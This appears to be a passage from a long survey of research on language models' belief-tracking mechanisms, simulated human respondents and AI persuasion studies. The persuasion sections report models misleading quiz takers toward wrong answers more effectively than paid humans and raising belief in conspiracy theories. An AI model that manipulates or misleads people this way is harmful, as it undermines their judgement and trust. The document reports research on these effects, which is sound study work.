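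A probe of this kind only adds up weighted evidence, so its success is informative about what the activations contain. Suppose they recorded the milk in the statement and whether Noor saw the swap only as two separate facts. The probe's total would have to be high for "almond, saw" and "oat, missed" but low for "oat, saw" and "almond, missed." Each pair contains almond, oat, saw and missed once, so the two pairs have the same combined total, and no choice of weights can get more than three of the four rows right. To get all four right, the probe needs activations in which the network has already combined the two facts.

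Yet Mistral-7B answered only 33% of the false-belief questions correctly. It often failed to use information that its middle layers contained, and a similar failure could explain the wrong predictions about Mary.

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) checked whether probes succeed merely because they have thousands of weights to adjust. When they retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels, accuracy dropped to chance. Across 12 models, probes read the character's belief more accurately in larger models. Post-training raised accuracy by up to 29 points in a small model but made little difference in the largest, which has 70 billion weights. Putting ten random fragments before the statement lowered accuracy on the character's belief, while accuracy on whether the statement was true stayed high. The representation of the character's belief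 inside the network is therefore sensitive to wording, as models' answers are in the story tests.

### Changing the activations

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and check how the network's answer changes. If the answer changes as predicted, and a random change of the same size to the activations has little effect, the activations help produce the answer.

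In Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, Zhu and colleagues pushed selected attention heads in the direction that their probes associated with a false statement that the character believes.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Both versions of a story right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random push | 33% | 97% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, belief push | 66% | 85% | 58% |
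| DeepSeek-7B | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief push | 74% | 63% | 38% |

The same directions also affected social reasoning tasks other than the one they came from. On questions about what a character would do next, Mistral-7B's false-belief score rose from 30% to 40%. On questions that required inferring a belief from an action, it rose from 22% to 38%, but the true-belief score fell from 91% to 73%. The directions barely increased how often DeepSeek-7B got both versions of a story right, so they may mainly have made the model more likely to answer that a character holds a false belief.

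Bortoletto and colleagues avoided this trade-off by instead adding the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers. They computed this difference from belief questions and applied it to questions about what the character will do, which raised the share of stories that Llama-2-70B got right in both versions from 48% to 73%. This fits the idea that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. However, the method also raised scores on control stories in which nothing relevant changed, so part of the gain may come from making right answers more likely in general.

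### How a model looks up who believes what

Steering shows that some activations matter, but not what computation they belong to. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps by which a model tracks beliefs, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used activation patching, which here meant running the model on two stories and copying activations from one run into the other.

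In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model answers "coffee." In a second story, Carla fills her container first and the drinks are different, so the answer is "tea." The researchers copied the activations at the end of the second prompt into the model's run on the first. The model answered "tea" when they copied activations after layer 56, but "beer" when they copied them between layers 34 and 52, which is wrong for both stories.

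The best explanation is that the middle layers do not yet hold the name of a drink. They hold something like "the drink mentioned first," which is tea in one story and beer in the other. Prakash and colleagues call the whole process a lookback:

1. The network marks each character, container and drink by its order of appearance.
2. Where the drink appears in the text, it stores the marks of the character and container that go with it.
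3. When the question comes, it carries the marks of the character and container in the question forward and looks for the place where the same marks are stored.
4. It retrieves the mark of the matching drink, and a few layers later uses that to fetch the word.

If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses another lookback to bring information about Carla's actions into its answer about Bob's beliefs, though exactly what that information contains is still uncertain. The researchers used 80 simple stories per experiment, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain why it sometimes fails. They also ran the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

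In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how a model separates belief from fact when it reads that Anna believes a cup is blue but the cup is really red. In three models with 7 to 14 billion adjustable numbers, the part of the activations that holds the color has no working label for "believed" or "real." Changing that part alters answers about Anna and answers about the cup almost equally. A separate part, active at the end of the question, selects which color the model gives as its answer. When the researchers removed one model's component for selecting beliefs, its accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero.

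A probe on the color word alone would have been misleading. It could distinguish believed colors from real ones perfectly, but the part of the activations that controlled the answer did not select between them.

This mechanism is not obviously about minds. In a companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han found the same mechanism for memories, hypothetical situations and paintings, such as a portrait that shows a red flower as purple.

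### Beliefs, photographs and Python

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) directly tests whether the mechanisms models use to reason about beliefs are specific to beliefs. It compares three kinds of problem, mostly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Problem | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives off; the owner moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice watches the owner move the truck |
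| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before the owner moves it | Someone photographs it after the move |
| Python code | `b = a.copy()`, and then an item in `a` changes; `b` keeps the old item | `b = a`, and then an item in `a` changes; `b` changes too |

The researchers then built pairs of prompts that differed either in whether Alice's belief was out of date or in the correct answer, but not both. In one pair, Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper in the first story and sees a move from Juniper to Elm in the second, so "Elm" is correct in both. If a head carries the information that her belief is out of date, copying its output from the first story into the second should push the answer toward Juniper, the old location in that story.

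For each head, they measured

score = (L_alt − L_correct) after copying − (L_alt − L_correct) before copying

where L is the raw number the model assigns to an answer before converting it to a probability, and "alt" is the answer that the copying should produce. This gives 1,920 scores per condition, a kind of fingerprint that shows which heads matter.

The heads fell into two mostly separate groups. Those in layers 29 to 35 track whether the belief differs from the current state of the world, and those in layers 36 to 46 retrieve the answer. When the stories differed in both ways, adding the patterns for each difference alone predicted the combined pattern almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). Gemma-2-27B-it, a Google model, showed the same order of layers and an equally good fit.

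The fingerprint for a mismatch was also similar across problems, with a correlation of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.87 between beliefs and code, and 0.85 between photographs and code. Similar fingerprints don't prove that the heads carry the same signal, so Sahin and colleagues took the mismatch signal from one kind of problem and added it to 22 of these heads while the model worked on another kind. The table shows how much this changed the answer, as a share of the change produced by the problem's own signal.

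| Signal taken from | Effect on beliefs | Effect on photographs | Effect on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

A signal that the model computes while working out the contents of a Python list can thus change its prediction of where Alice will look for tacos. This is hard to explain if the model is reciting false-belief stories it has read, because remembered plots about people leaving rooms wouldn't help it work out what a list contains. It also counts against a circuit used only for reasoning about minds, which should be inactive when the question is about a photograph or a program.

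The evidence against memorization is stronger than the evidence against specialized circuits. A model could still have learned a very abstract template, such as "the thing changed after the record was made, so give the old value," that would fail in a messier story. It could also have parts it uses only for beliefs, alongside the shared parts that were found, and the modest transfer between code and stories is consistent with that. The experiments used three story plots with a single change in each, and did not cover wants, intentions or beliefs about beliefs.

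It is only partly clear how the mismatch signal produces the answer. Normally, when Alice's belief is out of date, the retrieval heads attend more to the old location. Removing the signal made them attend more to the current one, but the model's accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%, so it evidently has other ways to reach the answer. Adding the signal when her belief was correct had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 93% to 64%, while a random change of the same size lowered it to 86%.

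### Parts that respond more to minds

A method borrowed from brain imaging gives some support for specialization. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked in 20 models for units that respond differently to stories about mental states than to control stories, including ones about outdated photographs and timetables. They selected at most 1% of the units and set them to zero. Scores fell on theory-of-mind tests and on tests of implied meaning, such as irony. The drop was slightly larger than when the researchers set the least responsive units to zero.

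So some parts of these networks respond more to minds than to photographs, but silencing those parts also harmed the models' ability to keep track of ordinary objects. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that both kinds of social task may rely on this more general ability. Sahin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

### Where the mechanism comes from

Sahin and colleagues studied only models that had been through post-training, so their results can't show whether the mismatch heads came from predicting text. *Mechanist* (2026) provides some evidence by following Pythia-1B, a base model with a billion adjustable numbers, through pretraining. It located heads that support answers about explicitly stated beliefs, and found that the model's ability to answer such questions changed in step with how much it depended on those heads. Text prediction alone can therefore produce at least a simple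 mechanism of this kind.

Apart from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, these models are small or medium-sized by current standards, and all of them are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Outside researchers can't run such experiments on models whose developers keep the networks private. The experiments also examine answers that a model gives immediately. A reasoning model can write down what Alice saw and read it back, so it may track beliefs partly in the text it writes.

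### Whether a general mechanism counts as understanding

Human brains seem to work differently, at least in part. Sahin and colleagues review imaging research showing that the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Its activity reflects the situation a person has in mind, whether or not the person is right. The model's mismatch heads do roughly the reverse, since they respond to a record being out of date, whatever its content. The adult homesigners in Nicaragua coped with outdated photographs but failed with false beliefs, which also suggests that people can have one ability without the other.

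The human case is not settled either. Alicia Callejas and colleagues (2011), whom Sahin and colleagues cite, asked whether the comparison with photographs tests theory of mind or just working memory. Psychologists also disagree about how people understand each other. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes three views, which are that people apply a folk theory of how minds work, that they imagine themselves in the other person's place, and that they do both. If the human brain turned out to use a general mechanism for handling outdated records, nobody would conclude that people don't understand each other.

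But the general mechanism can't be enough for understanding. The program that runs Python code also keeps a copied list separate from the original, without understanding Alice. A belief differs from a photograph because it combines with desires to produce actions. Because Alice wants tacos, her outdated belief will lead her to drive to the wrong street. To understand her in this sense, a model must connect the mismatch between her belief and reality to what she saw, what she wants and what she will do. GPT-4o's inconsistent predictions about Jason show that such connections can be unreliable. Zhu and colleagues found transfer from questions about beliefs to questions about actions, which is modest evidence that some of these connections exist.

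These findings would not persuade Searle. In the Chinese room, he imagined himself doing very much what the model does when it matches a mark stored beside a drink with a mark carried forward from the question. He would say that finding the rulebook inside the network does not mean the network understands. The findings are stronger evidence against the claim that models only repeat familiar stories.

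Researchers have not tested whether a model uses these representations when it interacts with someone. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the decisive experiment would be to change a model's representation of another player's beliefs midway through a game that requires theory of mind, without asking the model about beliefs, and see whether its moves change. The paper reports that no one is known to have done this.

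## Predicting how real people answer and behave

According to the practice objection, understanding people takes practice on them. If so, a system that has never tried anything out on anyone should be bad at predicting how people will react. Experiments on real people are a good test of this because nobody can deduce their results, such as whether a leaflet will persuade 2% of its readers or 20%. Sam's belief about the bag of popcorn, by contrast, follows from the story she appears in.

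### Making and scoring a simulated respondent

A simulated respondent is a model that answers a survey or experiment as a given person or group would. The researcher describes a person, say a 58-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio, adds the question and anything the nurse is supposed to have read, and asks the model for her answer. Argyle and colleagues (2023) called a collection of such descriptions a "silicon sample." They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of people from an American election survey. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3 closely reproduced the political attitudes of groups.

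To simulate an experiment, the researcher shows some simulated respondents a message and leaves it out for others:

predicted effect = average simulated answer with the message − average without it

A common score is the correlation between predicted and true effects over many experiments. A model can score well by getting the order of the effects right, even if it gets their sizes wrong. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1, even though every prediction is twice the true effect.

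To test how well a model simulates particular people, researchers count how often its answers match theirs. People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers often ask them the same questions again some weeks later and divide the model's match rate by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. A model that matches 60% of answers, for people who repeat 80% of theirs, has a relative accuracy of 75%. A model can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Someone who answers yes at random four times in five will repeat her answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always guesses yes will match her answer 80% of the time.

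Neither score shows whether the simulated answers vary as much as real ones. Suppose a town asks ten residents to rate a plan to close the high street to cars, from 1 (terrible) to 7 (excellent), and a model simulates the same ten residents' answers. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the average.

| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 4.0 | 2.14 |
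| Simulated residents | 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 0.45 |

The simulated average is exactly right, but the simulation doesn't show the town that two residents in ten hate the plan. Now suppose a leaflet raises both averages by 0.5, to 4.5, without changing the spread. Psychologists usually report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. Among the real residents, d is 0.5 ÷ 2.14, or 0.23, which is a small effect, but among the simulated residents it is 0.5 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.1, which would be enormous for a leaflet. Too little variety can therefore make effects look exaggerated even when the model predicts the change in the average exactly.

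### Forecasting the results of experiments

In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated the participants, and its predictions correlated 0.85 with 476 real effects, matching or beating human forecasters.

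GPT-4's training data might have included reports of some of these experiments. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the later version in *Nature*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants and checks for this. The correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted when the training data ended, so recall of the results can't explain the success. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well.

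The forecasts were much less accurate about the size of effects. Bickley, an economist who reviewed the study for The Conversation, reports that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as big as the real ones, and that combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than either alone. The team also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments at once. Correlations were lower there, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason for the drop is that the treatments in a megastudy usually all aim to change the same thing, whereas across 70 unrelated experiments a forecaster gets some credit just for knowing which subjects people will change their minds about.

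*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could forecast the results of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. This is a single study, but the gap between the two models is large. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used 276 field experiments, which record what people do in ordinary life, and its system predicted 78% of the outcomes correctly. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the answers may have been in the training data.

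A model may predict a treatment's average effect without predicting whom it works on, which matters to anyone trying to influence a particular person. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on another condition.

Some tests from 2026 are less conclusive because the model may have seen the human results in training. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, reran three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o in place of the participants, who had decided alone, in groups of equals, or as advisers to a leader. The model matched the human result in all three individual experiments, and its effects went in the same direction as the human ones in five of six group comparisons.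 But Kertzer and colleagues had published the human results in 2022, two years before GPT-4o came out, and one of the three tasks is the textbook problem in which people accept more risk when outcomes are described as lives lost rather than lives saved. A cleaner design has the model answer before people do. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (August 2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted the overall pattern of answers months before anyone had seen the questions.

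*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (November 2026) compared language models with conventional statistics. It scored whether models correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups, such as whether the old favor a policy more than the young do, and gave half a point for predicting no difference. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.9%, the newer Opus 5.5 scored 80.9%, and a statistical model that used only demographics scored 76.8%. The language models did better, but much simpler methods could achieve most of their accuracy.

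These results seriously weaken the practice objection as it applies to average reactions. GPT-4 had run no experiments of its own, yet it ranked the effects of messages about as well as pooled forecasts from people who had lived among other people all their lives. It did not learn purely from text, since its post-training included human ratings. But ratings of a chatbot's answers contain little about how a cross-section of Americans will respond to a message about vaccines, so the model more likely learned from the written record of how people have responded to things before. Still, it mostly predicted how people would fill in a survey right after reading something the model hadn't written, which is easier than finding the right words for one person.

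### A thousand particular people

Predicting individuals is harder. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer asked for their life stories and their views on current issues, and followed up on their answers. Participants also completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes) and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, questionnaire and games. The researchers have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5.

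Claude then answered as each participant, given different amounts of information. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict and dropped survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The last two columns show error, so lower is better.

| Information about the person | Survey answers matched | Personality, average error (1–5 scale) | Economic games, average error (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
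| None: the same guess for everyone | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The guess in the first row is the sample's most common answer to each survey question, or the average score, and needs no AI. Demographics barely improved on it, so the usual simulated respondent, which is built from demographics, contains almost no information about the individual. With the interview and the survey answers, Claude's relative accuracy was 92% (72.8 ÷ 79.5), but giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. A fairer summary is that Claude closed about two-thirds of the gap between the common answer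 and the person's own consistency.

Some of the gain came from finding answers already in the interviews. Participants had stated the answer to about one question in ten, often in reply to something else, and had said enough to infer it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Accuracy was 67.1% with a random fifth of the interview, and a bullet-point summary did almost as well as the full transcript (68.7%), so what people said mattered far more than how they said it.

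Even with two hours of someone's life story, Claude predicted that person's choices in the games no better than a baseline that assumes everyone behaves like the average player. In one of the games, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. What people say about themselves may not reveal what they do when money is at stake, or the model may be unable to infer their behavior from what they say.

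*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers built "digital twins" of people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news story to views on hiring by algorithm. To measure accuracy, they divided the gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that guesses 6 when the person says 5 scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers.

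| What GPT-4.1 received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Everything, including the 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy and yielded a correlation that Peng and colleagues compare to the one between height and intelligence. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The twins did somewhat better on questions about conflict, helping others and social cognition, and worse on politics and on questions where one answer makes a person look good.

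Part of the contrast with Park and colleagues comes from how closely the model's information resembled what it had to predict. Claude used attitudes to predict other attitudes, which tend to go together, while the twins faced new tasks that often had little to do with anything the people they represented had said. The economic games fit this explanation because the model again had to use self-descriptions to predict something of a different kind, and the self-descriptions did not improve its predictions. Claude was also a stronger model than the one behind the twins, but Peng and colleagues did not get better results by switching models, which suggests that this was not the main difference.

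### Too little variety and too much good sense

In 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues measured this and several related distortions.

| Measure | People | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, relative to people's | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
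| Average correlation between pairs of attitudes | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Size of experimental effects (Cohen's d), relative to people's | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

The middle two rows measure stereotyping. Simulated conservatives are conservative about nearly everything, whereas real ones hold many views that don't match the label. Rich information reduced all four distortions by about half. The last row rests on only five experiments, but it matters to anyone planning a study with simulated people. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who expected an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

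More information keeps a simulation from being generic. When Claude worked from demographics, its answers matched its own generic answers 75% of the time and the actual person's answers 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, the figures were 64% and 73%. Using a better model doesn't solve the problem by itself, because in the demographic condition Claude Opus 5.5 lost variety in its answers, while the older GPT-4o showed little of that loss.

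Twins were also more accurate for richer and better-educated people, and for moderates. In Park and colleagues' data, the accuracy gap between education groups shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7 once the model had the interview and survey answers. That is smaller than the 3.5-point gap in how consistently those groups repeat their own answers. DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, reports that more detailed descriptions made simulated answers more progressive, but Park and colleagues found almost no political slant either way.

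Li and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in a prompt's wording among the main unsolved problems, along with inconsistent answers when a questionnaire reverses an item, for example from "I am talkative" to "I am quiet." Twins also did worse when different participants saw different versions of a question. Peng and colleagues link this to earlier findings that models don't treat such variation as random. If an experimenter assigns prices at random and asks whether the respondent would buy a jar of coffee for $20, a model may take the price as a sign that the coffee is unusually good or the shop expensive, because in ordinary writing it would be. The model then estimates P(buy | price) when the experimenter wants P(buy | do(price)), the same confusion that made the furniture shop's apologies seem to cause anger.

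The strangest failure is that the twins were too sensible. They made no mistakes on matters that the people they simulated knew only vaguely. They also did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes the similar but better one more popular, or the compromise effect, in which people drift toward the middle option. Peng and colleagues then compared two tests of the default effect, people's habit of sticking with whatever option someone has preselected. The twins did not show it in a new test but showed it strongly in a classic published one, evidently because their training data included descriptions of the effect. The altered false-belief stories revealed the same pattern, which is a reason to discount any success on a famous experiment.

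In Park and colleagues' games, too, simulated players stayed closer than real ones to the choice that earns the most money, however much the model knew about the person. This is the best evidence so far for Cegłowski's idea that a cleverer mind may be unable to imitate a less clever one, but it is not very strong. When the researchers trained a different model on real players' choices, it became too generous, an error that too much calculation would be unlikely to cause. Post-training, which rewards correct and sensible answers, could also explain the first result.

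### Norms and impressions of other people

Judging what other people would find acceptable, or what they would think of someone, is closer to everyday social understanding than forecasting survey results is. The evidence that AI can make such judgments is mixed. Chen and colleagues' system had particular difficulty with field experiments that involved social norms, ethnicity and ethical dilemmas. Norms are often unspoken, and the result of an experiment on them may depend on how a particular community treats people who break them.

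Models do better with impressions of well-known people. *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* reports that ChatGPT-4's personality ratings of public figures came close to the public's, and describes the results as comparable to those of purpose-built models. The study compared the ratings with other people's opinions, not with the figures' actual personalities. The press publishes such opinions about celebrities every day, but not about someone like a new colleague.

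### Models trained on human choices

Developers can also train a model further on records of what people did, which is called fine-tuning. Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on people's choices in psychology experiments, and they said the resulting model, Centaur, could predict and simulate behavior in any experiment that can be described in words. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that critics quickly challenged this claim, questioning what exactly Centaur predicts. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins did worse when built on Centaur than on GPT, though they acknowledge that the older Llama model underlying Centaur or the format of their questions may explain the difference.

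*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training, the fine-tuned model's answers were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. Its match with the General Social Survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than the much larger Claude's. In the economic games, its average error fell to 0.24, but it did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

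In these cases, the models learned about people from direct records of behavior rather than from ordinary text. The results show that such records can supply something pretraining leaves out, which supports the practice objection. They don't support its strong form, because other people ran the experiments that the models learned from.

### Whether simulated people can replace real ones

Most researchers who have tested simulated respondents advise against using them as substitutes for real people. Li and colleagues recommend them for generating hypotheses, and Bickley for trying out ideas before an expensive study. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls replacing participants unreliable. Bickley also cites a warning by Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett about "illusions of understanding," in which plausible output leads users to overestimate how much they have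 learned. He points out that a simulated public has no stake in a new tax and is least trustworthy on new issues and on groups who write little online. Companies also change or withdraw their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

A more promising use is to let a small human sample correct a large simulated one. Suppose a researcher has real answers from 100 people, simulated answers for the same 100, and simulated answers for thousands of others. Then

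estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (real − simulated) for the 100

If the simulated average is 4.6 and the simulations of the 100 people average 0.4 too high, the estimate is 4.2. Subtracting the 0.4 removes the model's bias, whatever its source. How much the simulations add depends on r, the correlation across people between simulated and real answers. With unlimited simulated answers and the best weighting, the sampling variance is 1 − r² times what the 100 people alone would give. At r = 0.6, the estimate is as precise as one from about 156 people without simulations. At the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, the equivalent is about 104 people, a gain hardly worth the effort. Zhu, Hu and colleagues tried a correction of this kind on human samples that overrepresented certain groups and found that the simulated answers helped only sometimes.

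An AI could also practice on simulated people, which would remove the practice objection altogether if they reacted as real people do. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. GPT-5 argued with real people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid," and they rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a good deal early on and then gradually moved part of the way back.

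A language model prompted only to play the person did not behave like this. Another model, acting as judge, scored the real conversations 80.0 out of 100 for human-likeness and the simulated ones 64.7. Moore and colleagues then built a simulator that stores linked beliefs, such as that short videos damage attention, as probabilities and adjusts them after each message. It scored 81.3, although a model's score does not prove that the simulator reacts like a person. The prompted model was also too easily moved by a naive persuader. Switching simulators changed which of the leading models ranked as the best persuader, so an AI that practiced on simulated people might only get better at persuading the simulator.

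## Contests of persuasion between AI and people

To test whether a model can change people's minds, not just predict their reactions, researchers have it argue with real people. The most informative experiments also have humans argue the same case to similar listeners. Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, hold a conversation, and rate it again. A persuader's effect, in percentage points, is the average final rating of its listeners minus that of a control group, which accounts for any drift in people's answers between the two ratings.

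### From parity to paid opponents

Many early comparisons found language models about as persuasive as people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. In one, a model's messages changed opinions on subjects such as smoking and gun control about as much as messages from human writers. In another, a model that discussed controversial topics in Hebrew did as well as human debaters, even though participants knew it was a machine. Other studies found people more persuasive, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in the studies' circumstances.

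In the best-known experiment of this period, AI was the only persuader. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, received each description and argued against it for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group that chatted with the AI about something neutral. Afterward, 27.4% of those who had discussed their conspiracy theory were below the middle of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In a second study, belief fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group.

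Many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly change conspiracy beliefs, because these beliefs satisfy a need for control, certainty or uniqueness. On that view, a persuader would have to address the need. GPT-4 Turbo mostly addressed the evidence, answering each believer's particular points. Belief fell by 5.8 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false.

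These figures come from the original article, which has since needed correcting. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the screening rules in the article differed from those in the analysis code, and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. In the corrected data, which Costello and colleagues posted in September 2026, the main analyses include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and belief still fell by an average of about 20% of its initial level. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

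The AI could persuade people even without the truth on its side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue with 3,996 Americans for or against conspiracy theories they were unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to do so.

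Liu and colleagues then matched AI against people who had money at stake. In their main experiment, participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned more for correct answers. Some had a chat partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the experimenters secretly picked one of the two answers at random for the partner to argue for, and human partners earned more when the quiz taker chose it. If the partner had no influence, quiz takers would choose that answer 50% of the time.

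| | No partner | Human partner | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz taker chose the partner's answer | – | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was thus better than the humans at both helping and misleading quiz takers. Its initial lead of about 13 points shrank by about one point per question, mostly on questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. When a quiz taker remained at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, Claude's later success rate with such people dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Human partners showed no such drop. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, did about as well as the humans overall but was better at misleading people.

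### What makes a political conversation persuasive

Neither experiment shows which features of a conversation make it persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) varied many of these features at once, having 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. There were again no human persuaders.

| What the researchers compared | Gain in points |
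|---|---|
| A conversation, against a 200-word message from the same model | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| GPT-4o from March 2025, against GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence, against "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.6 |
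| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are about the same size, so the 3.5-point gap between them presumably comes from OpenAI's post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind, then used it to choose among replies. Choosing replies this way raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations added almost nothing.

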